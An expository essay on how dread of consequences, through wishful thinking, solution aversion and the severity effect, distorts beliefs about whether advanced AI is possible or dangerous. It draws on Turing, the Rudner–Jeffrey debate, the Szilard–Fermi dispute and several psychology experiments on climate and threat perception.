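# How dread of consequences distorts belief about whether advanced AI is possible or dangerous

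## What does it mean for dread to distort a belief?

People sometimes judge whether a claim is true by how much they would dislike its consequences. Psychologists have looked for this habit in disputes over climate change and health, and suspicions of it are common in the dispute over artificial intelligence. The claims there concern advanced AI, meaning AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, and possibly far better. Dread of such machines may lead one person to look for reasons to think them impossible, and another to think them more likely or more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

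Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped to found computer science, described the first reaction in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation, and then worked through nine objections. One, which he called the "heads in the sand" objection, is that the consequences would be dreadful if machines could think, so "let us hope and believe that they cannot do so".

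Turing thought that people seldom put the argument this openly but that it affects most of those who think about the matter at all. He said people like to believe that humanity is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like this superiority to be necessary, because then humanity could not lose it. He expected the feeling to be strong among intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do and are more inclined to base their belief in human superiority on it. He considered the argument too insubstantial to need refuting and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate, perhaps in the transmigration of souls.

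Turing had no data for this psychological claim, and his argument did not depend on it. He suspected that the same feeling explained the popularity of the theological objection, which holds that only an immortal soul can think. He replied that an omnipotent God could give a soul to an elephant, and so could give one to a machine. He thought people doubted that a machine could ever be kind, fall in love or do something really new because they had generalised from the thousands of machines they had seen, all ugly and each useful for one narrow purpose. The same disbelief can therefore come from fear or from ordinary experience, and knowing its source does not settle whether it is correct.

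### Appeals to consequences

An appeal to consequences is the fallacy of inferring that a claim is true or false from how good or bad it would be if it were true. *And then you are left holding the baby*, a paper on arguments of this type, describes the error as an illegitimate step from a normative premise (something would be good or bad) to a descriptive standpoint (something is or is not so). In Turing's example, the premises are that humanity would lose its commanding position if machines could think, and that this would be dreadful. Both premises could be true even if machines can think.

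Consequences are a legitimate basis for deciding what to do, but not for deciding what is true. The philosopher Douglas Walton gives an example of each in *Dialectical Shifts Underlying Arguments from Consequences*. In the first, a doctor tells a patient to eat less salt because too much of it raises blood pressure, which is bad. In the second, a speaker argues that a defendant must be found guilty because an acquittal would cause riots. The risk of riots is a good reason to put more police on the streets, but it isn't evidence that the defendant committed the crime.

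Another of Walton's examples shows why such arguments persuade. A speaker says the United States was justified in its war with Mexico in the 1840s, and adds that questioning this is unpatriotic and comforts the enemy. Walton points out that the added premises do support the conclusion that people should not question the war in public. That conclusion is so similar to the disputed one that a listener may not notice the swap.

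Something similar happens in writing about AI. The philosopher Huw Price (2023) collected several dismissals of the idea that AI could destroy humanity. He quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that called "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive. If this claim about the effects of discussing extinction is correct, it matters for what journals should print, but it doesn't change the probability of extinction. Price also quotes a *Washington Post* article that described the danger as purely hypothetical. That is a claim about the evidence, so anyone who disagrees has to answer it with evidence.

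The fears behind Turing's objection can also inform a decision without distorting a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* lists them: humans would lose their best reason for thinking themselves superior, and machines might supplant or come to dominate them. None of this counts against the possibility of thinking machines, but the entry adds that someone who took the worries seriously might see them as reasons to stop trying to build such machines. That person has to believe the machines are possible, because otherwise the fears would give them no reason to stop.

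### Possible, near or dangerous

Dread can affect three separate claims: that advanced AI is possible, that it is near, and that it is dangerous. Turing treated these separately. He asked whether there are "imaginable computers" that would do well in his test, guessed that such machines would exist in about fifty years, and touched on danger only when he mentioned humanity's commanding position. Many people accept one or both of the first two claims without the third. Even the first is still disputed. *Has AI Succeeded?* (Rapaport, 2026) analyzes the disagreement over whether large language models, the systems behind chatbots, have passed Turing's test, and whether passing it is a sign of thought.

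In the "heads in the sand" objection, a person dreads the danger of thinking machines and responds by doubting that they are possible. This removes the whole worry, because if machines cannot think, nobody needs to ask when they will or what they will do. But a person who mainly dreads regulation doesn't need to deny so much. An investor in an AI company, for example, has good reason to want advanced AI to be possible and near, and would find it convenient to doubt only that it is dangerous. Which of these claims someone doubts may therefore be a clue to what they dread, but it is a weak one, because the evidence that advanced AI is possible, near or dangerous also differs in kind and strength.

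### Outcome and remedy

The investor's case introduces a second distinction, between a dreaded outcome and a dreaded remedy. A dreaded outcome is the bad event that would follow if a claim were true, such as mass unemployment or loss of control over AI. A dreaded remedy is the unwelcome action that would seem necessary if the claim were true, such as strict regulation, a halt to development, or giving up one's career. Dread of either can make a person believe a claim less strongly than their evidence supports, which is dismissal, or more strongly, which is amplification. The people in the next four examples are invented.

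A literary translator who has spent thirty years on her craft reads that software will soon translate as well as she does. She finds the prospect unbearable, so she accepts the first argument she comes across that real translation needs a human soul. Her dread has made her less confident that advanced AI is possible.

A father thinks there is a 5% chance that AI systems will wipe out humanity. He then reads a detailed story in which this happens, and pictures his own children in it. His dread of that outcome raises his estimate to 30%, although the story contains no argument that is new to him.

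An engineer at an AI company sees that if advanced AI were dangerous, she ought to resign, or at least support a halt that would end her project. She searches each argument that it is dangerous until she finds a flaw, but doesn't do the same with arguments that it is safe. Her dread of resigning or losing the project has lowered her belief that the danger is real. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, describes this pressure from his own experience in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), where he writes that accepting the danger means "questioning our own role, the value of our work".

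The remaining case is harder to see, because the unwelcome action follows from the reassuring claim. Suppose a campaigner has left a good job to work on AI safety. If advanced AI turned out to pose little danger, he would have to admit that the move was a mistake and start again. So he holds reassuring results to a stricter standard than alarming ones, and remains more confident of the danger than his evidence supports.

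Real people often have both a motive for rejecting a belief and arguments against it. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay in the magazine Noema by Richards, Agüera y Arcas, Lajoie and colleagues, warns that attention to human extinction may keep society from dealing with the harm that AI does today. A reader could see that unwelcome consequence as a motive for dismissing the risk. But the essay also argues that extinction by a rogue AI is extremely unlikely, because it depends on dubious assumptions about how life, intelligence and technology evolve and because a superintelligent system would run into many physical limits. Whether those arguments are sound doesn't depend on what the writers dislike.

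Psychologists have names for most of this. Motivated reasoning is searching for or weighing evidence to reach the conclusion one wants rather than the most accurate one. It is limited by the fact that people mostly need a case they could defend to others, so it tends to appear as a double standard for evidence, like the engineer's, and seldom as Turing's open "let us hope and believe". Wishful thinking is judging an outcome more likely because one wants it, or less likely because one fears it, as the translator does. Solution aversion is disbelieving in a problem because one dislikes the remedy associated with it. The psychologists Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay introduced the term in 2014 and supported the idea with experiments. The father shows a severity effect, the opposite of wishful thinking, in which he judges the outcome more likely because it would be so bad.

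A person can be terrified of an event and still estimate its probability correctly, so fear alone is not a distortion. Bengio, writing about his young grandson, says that he cannot rationally reject the catastrophic possibilities and that he cannot ignore his empathy for the boy. That empathy is a reason to care about the probability, and it would distort his belief only if it had changed his estimate.

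### How much evidence is enough to act on

Consequences rightly determine how probable a danger must be before it makes sense to act. Suppose a precaution does 1 unit of harm, through expense, delay or anything else, and would prevent 100 units of harm if the danger is real.

| | Danger is real | Danger is not real |
|---|---|---|
| Take the precaution | lose 1 | lose 1 |
| Do nothing | lose 100 | lose 0 |

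The precaution always costs 1. Doing nothing costs 100 if the danger is real and nothing otherwise, so if the danger has probability *p*, doing nothing costs 100 × *p* on average. The precaution is therefore the better choice when *p* is above 1%. In general, one should act if the probability of the danger exceeds the cost of the precaution divided by the loss it prevents.

Someone who puts the danger at 3% should therefore take this precaution, because the expected loss from doing nothing is 3 units. If the possible loss were only 20 units, the threshold would be 5%, and the same person should not take the precaution. The size of the possible loss changes the threshold, but nothing in the table makes it a reason to change *p*, which is 3% in both cases.

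The rule does not always favour precaution, because the threshold rises when a precaution is less effective or costs more. A precaution that works only half the time prevents an expected loss of 50, so its threshold is 2%. A halt to AI development would cost far more than 1 unit, and its threshold would be proportionally higher. So one person can think a catastrophe unlikely and still favour strict measures, while another accepts the same probability and opposes them as too expensive. Neither has misjudged the evidence. Both face an asymmetric loss, meaning that an error in one direction does more harm than an error in the other, but they disagree about how large the difference is.

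A decision of this kind can easily be mistaken for a belief. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey (1956) illustrated the difference in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* with a dialogue of Plato's. Meno argues that inquiry can never succeed, and Socrates answers, in part, that people will be better and braver if they think they ought to inquire. Jeffrey read this apparent appeal to consequences as a calculation about whether to inquire. He put the value of knowledge at 1,000 units, "for amusement", and found that it is rational to inquire even if the chance of success is as low as .001. Socrates could therefore have agreed that Meno was probably right and still gone on inquiring. Jeffrey described the "faith" involved as commitment to a line of action, not intellectual acceptance of a thesis.

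People confuse the two, perhaps partly because actions are often all or nothing. Jeffrey imagined a skater who thinks the ice on a lake is four times as likely to hold as to break. A bettor could adjust his stake to the odds, but the skater can only go onto the ice or stay off it. Once he is on it, he looks exactly like a man who is certain it will hold.

Jeffrey also examined the "minimax" rule, under which a person ignores probabilities and chooses the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The statistician Abraham Wald had proved that, under weak conditions, anyone who follows this rule chooses as if the least favourable starting probabilities were the true ones. The opposite rule is to judge each option only by its best possible result. Jeffrey objected that both rules presuppose "great sensitivity on the part of Nature to human likes and dislikes". Amplification and dismissal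 make the same mistake, because both assume that the facts depend on what people fear. Jeffrey allowed that extreme caution might still be wise in some decisions, but admitted that he could not say which.

### Whether scientists should accept or only report

Jeffrey was replying to the philosopher Richard Rudner, who had argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that weighing the consequences of error is part of doing science. Rudner reasoned that scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely. A scientist who accepts one must therefore decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist should demand great confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but needs much less to accept that a batch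 of belt buckles is free of defects.

Rudner thought the point applied to all of science, and he mentioned a case with higher stakes than buckles. He wrote that it would be interesting to know what probability the Manhattan Project scientists demanded, before they set off the first atomic bomb, for the hypothesis that no uncontrollable chain reaction would occur. He also wondered whether they ever asked themselves the question in that form.

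Jeffrey agreed with the reasoning but rejected the premise that scientists accept hypotheses. A hypothesis about a batch of polio vaccine doesn't specify who will receive it, and the same probability that the batch is free of live virus might justify injecting a pet monkey but not a child. A scientist who simply accepts the hypothesis will therefore serve either the vet or the doctor badly. Adopting the strictest standard doesn't help, because it is too strict for everyone else. The scientist should instead give both of them the probability and let each decide.

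Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that concluding the probability is, say, 90% is itself accepting a hypothesis, so scientists must still consider the consequences of error. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities either. He conceded that his view needed a satisfactory theory of probability, which nobody had, and that it did not resemble actual science, since textbooks list Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism as laws without giving a degree of confirmation. He granted that these difficulties might be fatal to his view but insisted that they could not save Rudner's.

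Philosophers still disagree about this. Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, reviews sixty years in which the argument has kept changing. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to attack Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policy makers, because they cannot avoid value judgments in practice. Jeffrey's position seems stronger for a question like the danger of AI, where a voter, a minister and the head of an AI company will all use the same estimate for different decisions. Still, Rudner and Jeffrey agreed on the point that matters most for the study of dread. Rudner thought the seriousness of a mistake should affect how strong the evidence must be before a hypothesis is accepted, but he never suggested that a worse mistake makes the hypothesis less probable.

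The dispute also affects how one should read experts. Suppose a careful researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. She says no when asked whether AI will cause a catastrophe. She also says no when asked whether she accepts that AI is safe, because an error there would be so grave that she would want far more than 95% confidence. She will look like a sceptic or an alarmed critic depending on which answer a newspaper prints. Readers can't learn from either answer that her estimate is 5%, let alone whether dread has distorted it.

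### Fermi, Szilard and the conservative thing to do

In early 1939, two capable physicists, Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, gave the word "conservative" opposite meanings. Szilard had just learned that uranium atoms split when they absorb a neutron. He saw that if the splitting released more neutrons, a chain reaction and a bomb might be possible, and he wanted physicists to keep this secret from Germany. He asked his colleague Isidor Rabi to raise the matter with Fermi, who was working on the same problem at Columbia University. Fermi's response was "Nuts!", according to Szilard's *Reminiscences* (1968).

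Szilard and Rabi went to ask Fermi what he meant. Fermi told them there was a remote possibility of a chain reaction, and when Rabi asked what "remote" meant, Fermi said 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it", and that a patient whose doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia would get excited. Szilard wrote that he and Fermi both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean playing down the possibility, while Szilard took it to mean assuming that the chain reaction would happen and taking every necessary precaution.

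Bengio retold the story in 2023 to explain why AI researchers disagree so sharply. He credited the political scientist Allan Dafoe with the point that caution means one thing in scientific inquiry and another in making decisions. Bengio wrote that researchers, as scientists, should avoid claims they cannot support, but as decision-makers they should also take precautions under uncertainty. On this reading, Fermi was applying a rule about what to assert and Szilard a rule about what to do. Each rule misleads people who mistake it for an estimate of probability. A physicist writing up a result is right to "play it down", but a government that takes this as an estimate will think the chance is far below 10 per cent. Planners can sensibly "assume that it will happen", though anyone who took that for a forecast would be badly misled. If keeping quiet did 1 unit of harm and a German bomb 100, the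 precaution was worth taking at any probability above 1 per cent, which is a tenth of Fermi's own figure.

The story has become a favourite among people who worry about AI. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, retells it but warns readers against drawing a moral about every remote possibility. The threshold rule supports that warning, since with the same stakes, a one-in-a-million chance would not have justified the secrecy. In the page's version, Fermi reconsiders after Rabi's remark, but Szilard remembered that he and Fermi disagreed from that first day.

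This account relies on Szilard's memory alone, and he was a party to the quarrel, but it includes details in Fermi's favour. Fermi had thought of the chain reaction independently and was already setting up an experiment to look for the neutrons, which suggests he was not avoiding the question. Szilard and his colleague Walter Zinn detected them on 3 March 1939, and Fermi's experiment also showed them once he had borrowed their neutron source. The two men still disagreed after the neutrons were confirmed, because Fermi wanted to publish the results and Szilard did not.

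## Do people deny a problem when they dislike the remedy?

It is hard to show that real people behave like the fictional engineer, who protects her project by finding a flaw in every argument that AI is dangerous. Many people who dislike a remedy also doubt the problem, but the doubt may have come first. Someone who thinks the climate is not warming will see a carbon tax as a waste of money. To test whether disliking a remedy causes the doubt, an experimenter has to give everyone the same evidence for a problem, vary the proposed remedy, and see whether belief in the problem changes.

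Campbell and Kay (2014), in *Solution Aversion*, studied this question in American political disputes. They wanted to explain why Republicans doubt climate science more than Democrats do. Some earlier accounts held that the problem itself frightens people into denial. Campbell and Kay suspected that the doubt came from dislike of the remedies people usually discuss, which for climate change are mostly taxes and regulation. None of their four studies concerned AI.

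### Four studies of climate, pollution and crime

Campbell and Kay's first study was a survey of 189 people, with no experimental manipulation. The neurologist Steven Novella quotes its figures in NeuroLogica Blog's *Solution Aversion and Motivated Reasoning* (2014): 60% of the Republicans and about 81% of the Democrats agreed with the science of climate change. Republicans also expected the remedies to be worse for the economy, with an average rating of −0.42, where negative numbers meant harm, compared with 0.55 for Democrats. That gap is only about half a standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the ratings roughly followed a bell curve, about three in ten Republicans were more hopeful about the remedies than the average Democrat.

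People who expected economic harm from the remedies also tended to be more sceptical of the science. Solution aversion would produce this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if people doubted the science first and therefore saw every remedy as a waste.

The second study was an experiment with 121 people, of whom 40 were Republicans. Everyone read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, along with a proposed remedy, which was either government regulation, such as a carbon tax, or green technology promoted through the free market. Among Republicans, 22% of those who read about regulation believed that temperatures would rise at least as much as the statement said, compared with 55% of those who read about the market remedy, according to Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, an account from the university where Campbell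 and Kay worked. Campbell and Kay also found that 33% of Republicans accepted that warming is real and human-caused after reading about regulation, compared with 68% after reading about markets.

The remedy made no difference to Democrats, but few of them would have found either remedy threatening, so this doesn't show that they are immune to solution aversion.

The third study was about air pollution that harms the lungs, and all 120 participants were Republicans. The more strongly they believed in free markets, the more their acceptance of the health risk depended on whether the remedy relied on markets or on government. Because the study included only Republicans, a simple difference between Republicans and Democrats cannot explain this result. But Campbell and Kay could only measure belief in free markets, not assign it, and people who hold that belief strongly may differ from other Republicans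 in many other ways.

For their fourth study, with just under 200 people, Campbell and Kay chose violent home break-ins as a problem with a remedy that would bother liberals. One version of the text proposed tighter gun control, and the other proposed looser gun laws, which would make it easier for householders to arm themselves. Supporters of gun control rated the problem as much less severe when the remedy was looser gun laws, with an average of −0.55 on a combined scale, against 0.21 when it was tighter gun control. The difference is nearly one standard deviation, which is very large for a change of a few sentences. Supporters of gun rights leaned the other way, but not by enough for Campbell and Kay to consider the effect reliable.

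In the fourth study, only the more liberal group clearly showed solution aversion. Campbell told Duke Today that people deny facts that threaten their ideologies, "left, right or center". The experiments show the effect on both sides, but with one topic for liberals and two for conservatives, they can't show whether it is equally strong on each.

### What the experiments isolate

Randomly assigning which remedy each person read about solves the main problem with the first study, because the two groups should have held similar beliefs about the climate beforehand, apart from chance differences. If they then differ in how much warming they expect, something in the remedy text caused the difference. The shift is hard to explain as a response to evidence unless the remedy told readers something about the source, for instance that the speaker was a political opponent they had reason to distrust.

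However, the sample is small enough that chance is a serious worry. The second study included 40 Republicans, and the reported percentages fit groups of 18 and 22. That would mean 4 of the 18 who read about regulation accepted the temperature estimate, compared with 12 of the 22 who read about markets. This difference is statistically significant at the 5% level on a standard chi-square test, but it would not be if one of those 12 people had answered differently. A rough 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 4 to 61 percentage points, so the true effect could be trivial or very large.

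Studies with groups this small also overestimate the effects they detect. With groups of 18 and 22 people, a difference has to be about 30 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true difference were 16 points, half of what Campbell and Kay observed, a study of this size would detect it only about one time in five, and would then report a figure around double the real one. The other 81 participants don't help, because the effect was absent among them. Campbell and Kay acknowledged that larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

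The temperature question has its own weakness, because the result counts only whether people expected at least 3.2 degrees of warming. A Republican who expected 3 degrees was counted the same as one who expected none. If many Republicans expected a figure close to 3.2, a shift of a few tenths of a degree could have produced much of the gap between 22% and 55%. That would still be a distortion, but a much milder one than the word "denial" suggests.

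Campbell and Kay also recruited their participants online, and people who volunteer for online surveys aren't representative of either party. This casts more doubt on how large the effect is nationally than on whether it exists.

Finally, the second study compared one remedy with another, and the Republican percentages don't include a group that read about no remedy. So we can't tell whether talk of regulation reduced belief or talk of markets increased it. If unwelcome remedies lower belief, campaigners who open by demanding a halt to AI may be creating some of the disbelief they complain about. If welcome remedies raise it, people might accept a weak case for danger because they like the proposed response.

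It is also hard to decide what counts as denying a problem. Novella prints an email from a climate sceptic who divides the issue into three propositions. The third is that warming is an imminent threat and must be countered. The correspondent says most sceptics reject it because any action would be ineffective or harmful. Those are reasons to reject the claim that warming must be countered, but not the claim that it is an imminent threat. The email could be an example of solution aversion, or its writer may have combined two claims in one sentence. A survey question that combines a problem with its remedy in this way will record opposition to the remedy as disbelief in the problem. The temperature question avoids this, but asking people to rate how "severe" home break-ins are may not, since they can take it as asking how much the government should do about them.

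### Geoengineering and the climate divide

A much larger experiment did include a group that read about no remedy. For *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*, published in a journal in 2015, Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues surveyed 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England in the summer of 2011. They removed 171 people who finished in under six minutes, leaving 2,829.

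Kahan and colleagues sorted participants by values, not by party. "Hierarchical individualists" are comfortable with social rank and want the government to leave people alone. "Egalitarian communitarians" want more equality and more collective responsibility. The researchers expected the first group to resist evidence of climate change because they see it as an indictment of commerce and industry, and the second to welcome it for the same reason. In their theory, people are protecting their standing among others who share their values. An ordinary person's opinion about the climate has almost no effect on the climate, but it can lose them friends. This motive differs from dread of a carbon tax, although the two would often have the same result.

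Each participant first read one of three invented news stories. In one, a group of scientists demanded stricter limits on carbon dioxide. In another, the same group called for investment in geoengineering, technology that alters the environment on a large scale to counteract warming. The third was about who should pay for traffic lights. Everyone then read the same scientific article, assembled from two real papers, which reported that carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere longer than scientists had thought. Among other things, they rated how convincing the article was and whether its authors were biased.

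The two groups disagreed about the article whichever story they had read, but by different amounts. In the regression results, a typical hierarchical individualist and a typical egalitarian communitarian (each one standard deviation from the average on both scales of values) rated the article about 1.7 standard deviations apart after the story about stricter limits, 1.4 after the one about traffic lights, and 1.2 after the one about geoengineering. Kahan and colleagues considered the last two gaps comparable, so the geoengineering story reduced polarization only in comparison with the call for stricter limits.

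This partly answers the question that Campbell and Kay's second study left open. The clearest change came from stricter limits, the remedy that hierarchical people hated. Reading about it made them more dismissive than reading about traffic lights did. Geoengineering, the remedy designed to please them, did not clearly make them less dismissive than offering no remedy. But the effect of the stricter limits appeared mostly among Americans, and the stories differed in more than their remedies. The story about limits had photographs of smokestacks and of women under a "SAVE THE CLIMATE" banner, while the geoengineering story had drawings of futuristic machines.

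Hierarchical individualists rated the article 0.17 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the one about limits, and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower, so the average rating hardly changed. The egalitarian communitarians' response is easy to overlook because they agreed with mainstream science. They found the same evidence more convincing when it came with a demand for policies they favoured.

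The stories had little effect, though, on how much the two types disagreed about the danger itself. The gap in how much they worried about climate change was about 1.8 standard deviations after the story on stricter limits and 1.7 after either of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is hard to reconcile with Campbell and Kay's finding that the remedy doubled the proportion of Republicans who accepted human-caused warming. Kahan and colleagues' study deserves more weight because it had 1,431 Americans and a reliable scale of several questions, while Campbell and Kay had 40 Republicans and a yes-or-no answer. But Kahan's study also described a different remedy and measured values instead of party. An unwelcome remedy probably makes people harder to persuade with new evidence, but it is much less clear that reading about one changes their view of a danger they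 have heard about for years.

### Skuce's objection

Andy Skuce, who wrote for the climate website Skeptical Science, thought the geoengineering experiment showed much less than Kahan claimed. *Does providing information on geoengineering reduce climate polarization?* (Skuce, 2015) reproduced the news story that participants had read. The story called limits on emissions "a wasteful and futile strategy", said geoengineering would spare consumers and businesses the cost of those limits, and expressed no doubt that the technology would work. Yet the abstract of Kahan's paper described geoengineering as a supplement to cutting emissions, not a replacement for it.

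Actual geoengineering is far less appealing. Skuce cited a US National Academy of Sciences estimate that removing carbon dioxide directly from the air would cost $400 to $1,000 per tonne, well above the usual cost of avoiding the emissions. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth would be cheap, but it is dangerous and would not stop the oceans from becoming more acidic. Either approach would need new taxes or international agreements on who controls the technology. Skuce guessed that hierarchical individualists would have been less keen on geoengineering if the story had mentioned these drawbacks. He cited a poll in which people who denied that the planet was warming overwhelmingly thought that adding material to the atmosphere would do more harm than good.

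This is a good objection to using the experiment as a guide for communicators, who have to tell the truth, but a weaker one to the psychological finding. An experimenter testing whether an attractive remedy makes people more receptive to evidence may reasonably invent one more attractive than anything available, much as a pharmacologist may start with a high dose. Skuce accepted part of this in a reply to a reader. He agreed that a fictitious remedy had slightly reduced polarization and said he would not have objected if the authors had described it as a bogus, painless cure.

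He also noticed that the other story called for a carbon dioxide concentration of 175 parts per million, which he took to be a typing error, since it would return the planet to the depths of an ice age. Any participant who recognised the figure as absurd had a good reason to distrust the scientists in the story, and perhaps scientists generally. Few probably did. But if the hierarchical individualists were more alert to such mistakes, some of their apparent aversion to the remedy was a reaction to the absurd figure.

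### When the remedy is itself frightening

Skuce wrote that nobody had yet tested how people respond to realistic information about geoengineering. A survey experiment with 2,509 US residents in April 2024 came much closer to that test. The researchers preregistered it, recording their hypotheses and planned analysis in advance. All participants read a short explanation of global warming. Some then read a balanced description of the risks and benefits of stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. Others read a message about cutting emissions, both messages, or nothing more.

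The description of aerosol injection had no significant effect on average support for eight climate policies, including a carbon tax and stricter fuel standards. It made people who read it on its own slightly more worried about warming, but among all those who read it, with or without the message on cutting emissions, the increase was only 0.04 standard deviations and not significant. Its effect on faith in technology was clearer. Readers were less confident that technology could solve the problem without large cuts in emissions, and more inclined to think that failing to cut them would force the world to deploy unproven and harmful technologies.

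If doubters mainly object to taxes and regulation, a technological remedy should make them take the problem more seriously. The researchers found weak evidence of this. Among people who said at the start they were not concerned or only slightly concerned, the description of the remedy raised support for climate policies by about 0.12 standard deviations, but the difference between them and everyone else narrowly missed significance (*p* = 0.051). The researchers asked how far humans cause warming before people read the messages, but not afterward, so the survey can't show whether the remedy changed anyone's acceptance of the science.

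Worry may plausibly have increased because people took the remedy as evidence of how bad the problem is, whether or not they liked it. A person who learns that experts are seriously considering spraying chemicals into the stratosphere may reasonably conclude that the situation must be bad, as a patient might when a doctor mentions surgery. This inference has the opposite effect to solution aversion. A proposal to halt AI development could have both effects, lowering belief in the danger among people who dread a halt and raising it among people who take the proposal as a sign of how worried the experts are. An average over the two groups could then show no change in belief.

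Ford School of Public Policy's *Private sector action may be linchpin to conservative support on climate change* (2021) describes research by Kaitlin Raimi and her colleagues, who suggested that action by private companies could win over conservatives and moderates. They also found that reading about such action made these groups less concerned about climate change, which reduced their support for government policies and cancelled out the gain. A simple version of solution aversion predicts more concern, because these readers had just heard of a remedy they could accept. But their response need not be a distortion. It is reasonable to worry less about a problem that someone is already dealing with, while still believing that it exists. Studies that measure concern are therefore weaker tests of solution aversion than studies that measure belief in a fact.

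### Extensions and replications

*Not My Pandemic* applied solution aversion to COVID-19 in an experiment with 438 Americans. Conservatives were more likely to dismiss the risks of the disease when the text they read highlighted government regulation. Liberals were less likely to support emergency authorization of the vaccines when the text highlighted market-oriented remedies. The first result supports solution aversion. The second is harder to interpret, because supporting a vaccine's authorization is a policy choice rather than a belief about how dangerous the virus is. Another experiment, in which 368 US adults read news stories about climate remedies, has the same limitation. Political ideology affected the participants' policy preferences in a way that fits solution aversion, but people can prefer their own side's policies without misjudging any fact.

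These experiments are conceptual extensions, which test the same idea with different materials. They show that the idea applies to other topics, but they can't confirm the size of the original effect, and when an extension fails, researchers can easily blame the new topic. None of the experiments described here directly replicated Campbell and Kay's by repeating the original procedure as closely as possible.

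An influential earlier study by Feygina and colleagues reported that people strongly inclined to defend the existing social system became more willing to protect the environment if they heard that doing so would preserve that system. The study had 41 participants, all students at New York University, divided between two groups. *Limited and Mixed Evidence for System-Sanctioned Change to Protect the Environment* reports a replication of that study, and notes that framing studies in environmental communication are rarely replicated and that several recent attempts had failed. Campbell and Kay's second study is also a test of framing in which the result depends on an interaction with ideology, and the group that mattered was just as small.

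A proper replication would need only about 135 Republicans in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the one Campbell and Kay reported. A third group of the same size could read the warming estimate without a remedy, which would show whether proposing regulation lowers belief or proposing a market remedy raises it. Asking participants for a temperature instead of a yes or no would show how much belief changes.

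## Does a dreaded outcome come to seem less likely, or more likely?

People can also dread the outcome itself, whatever anyone proposes to do about it. Psychologists have reported two opposite effects of this dread. One is wishful thinking, which makes a feared event seem less likely, as it did for the translator who decided that real translation needs a soul. The other is the severity effect, which makes the event seem more likely, as it did for the father who pictured his children in a story about extinction. If both effects occur, knowing that someone is afraid doesn't tell us whether their estimate is too low or too high.

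### Waiting for a shock

Some of the best evidence for wishful thinking about bad outcomes comes from five experiments with 1,714 people, reported by Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues (2024) in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In the first, 60 people in Amsterdam had one wrist connected to a device that gave electric shocks. A striped pattern flashed on a screen for 150 milliseconds, and they had to say whether it tilted left or right. The threatening tilt was left in some blocks of trials and right in others, and a threatening pattern carried a one-in-three chance of a shock within eight seconds. Participants' answers did not affect the shocks, and accurate answers could earn them money, so they had every practical reason to report what they saw.

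In the first experiment, which used shocks, participants correctly identified 72.3% of the safe patterns and 68.6% of the threatening ones. The next three experiments used losses of money instead, and the gaps were about 17, 4 and 8 percentage points. Across all four experiments, average accuracy was 78.1% for safe patterns and 69.8% for threatening ones.

These gaps make the bias look larger than it was because they count it twice. A leaning towards "safe" raises accuracy on safe patterns and also lowers it on threatening ones. If the two kinds of pattern were equally common, the averages mean that people reported a threatening pattern about 46% of the time instead of 50%. In the shock experiment, participants also stated how confident they were, and on average they put the probability that they had seen a threatening pattern at 48.6%, which is a reliable but very small shift in belief.

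The bias was larger when the evidence was vague. In the shock experiment, the gap was about 8 points for the patterns that were hardest to read but about 2.5 points for the easier ones, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The other three experiments also showed more bias on harder patterns.

Paying people more for accuracy mostly did not reduce their bias. In two of the experiments, the larger bonus was 200 times the smaller one (£10 instead of 5p). People offered more took longer and said they concentrated harder, but in the first three experiments they were no less biased. They may have had no way to use the extra effort, because they could not keep inspecting a pattern after it vanished. In the fourth experiment, participants had up to 40 seconds to decide whether most of 100 dots were red or blue, so they could count them. Higher pay reduced the bias among people who sometimes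 counted, by leading them to gather better evidence. The 36 people who always counted were right 88% of the time and showed little bias at any level of pay.

The gap does not seem to come mainly from participants feeling that answering "safe" would prevent the loss. Engelmann and colleagues asked them afterwards what had caused the losses, and the 81% who answered correctly had an average gap of 8.3 points, close to the 9.7 points among the rest. Carelessness caused by fear would not explain why participants did better on safe patterns than on patterns shown when no money was at risk.

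In the fifth experiment, half of the 600 participants started with £16 and lost 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared. The others started with nothing and gained 50p whenever a certain pattern appeared, so both groups could expect to finish with £8. Those facing losses showed a gap of about 14 points towards optimism, while those hoping for gains showed one of about 5 points towards pessimism. Engelmann and colleagues think this difference explains why earlier laboratory studies, most of which offered prizes, found so little wishful thinking.

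### Hopeful guesses and sober probabilities

One of those earlier studies doesn't fit the explanation well, because its participants did face losses. In *The Elusive Wishful Thinking Effect*, Bar-Hillel and Budescu (1995) showed people a grid or a jar of beads, each in two colours, and asked for the probability of drawing one of the colours at random. Estimates were no higher when the draw would bring a gain than when it would bring a loss. However, participants could see the proportions, which left less room for hope than a pattern shown only briefly.

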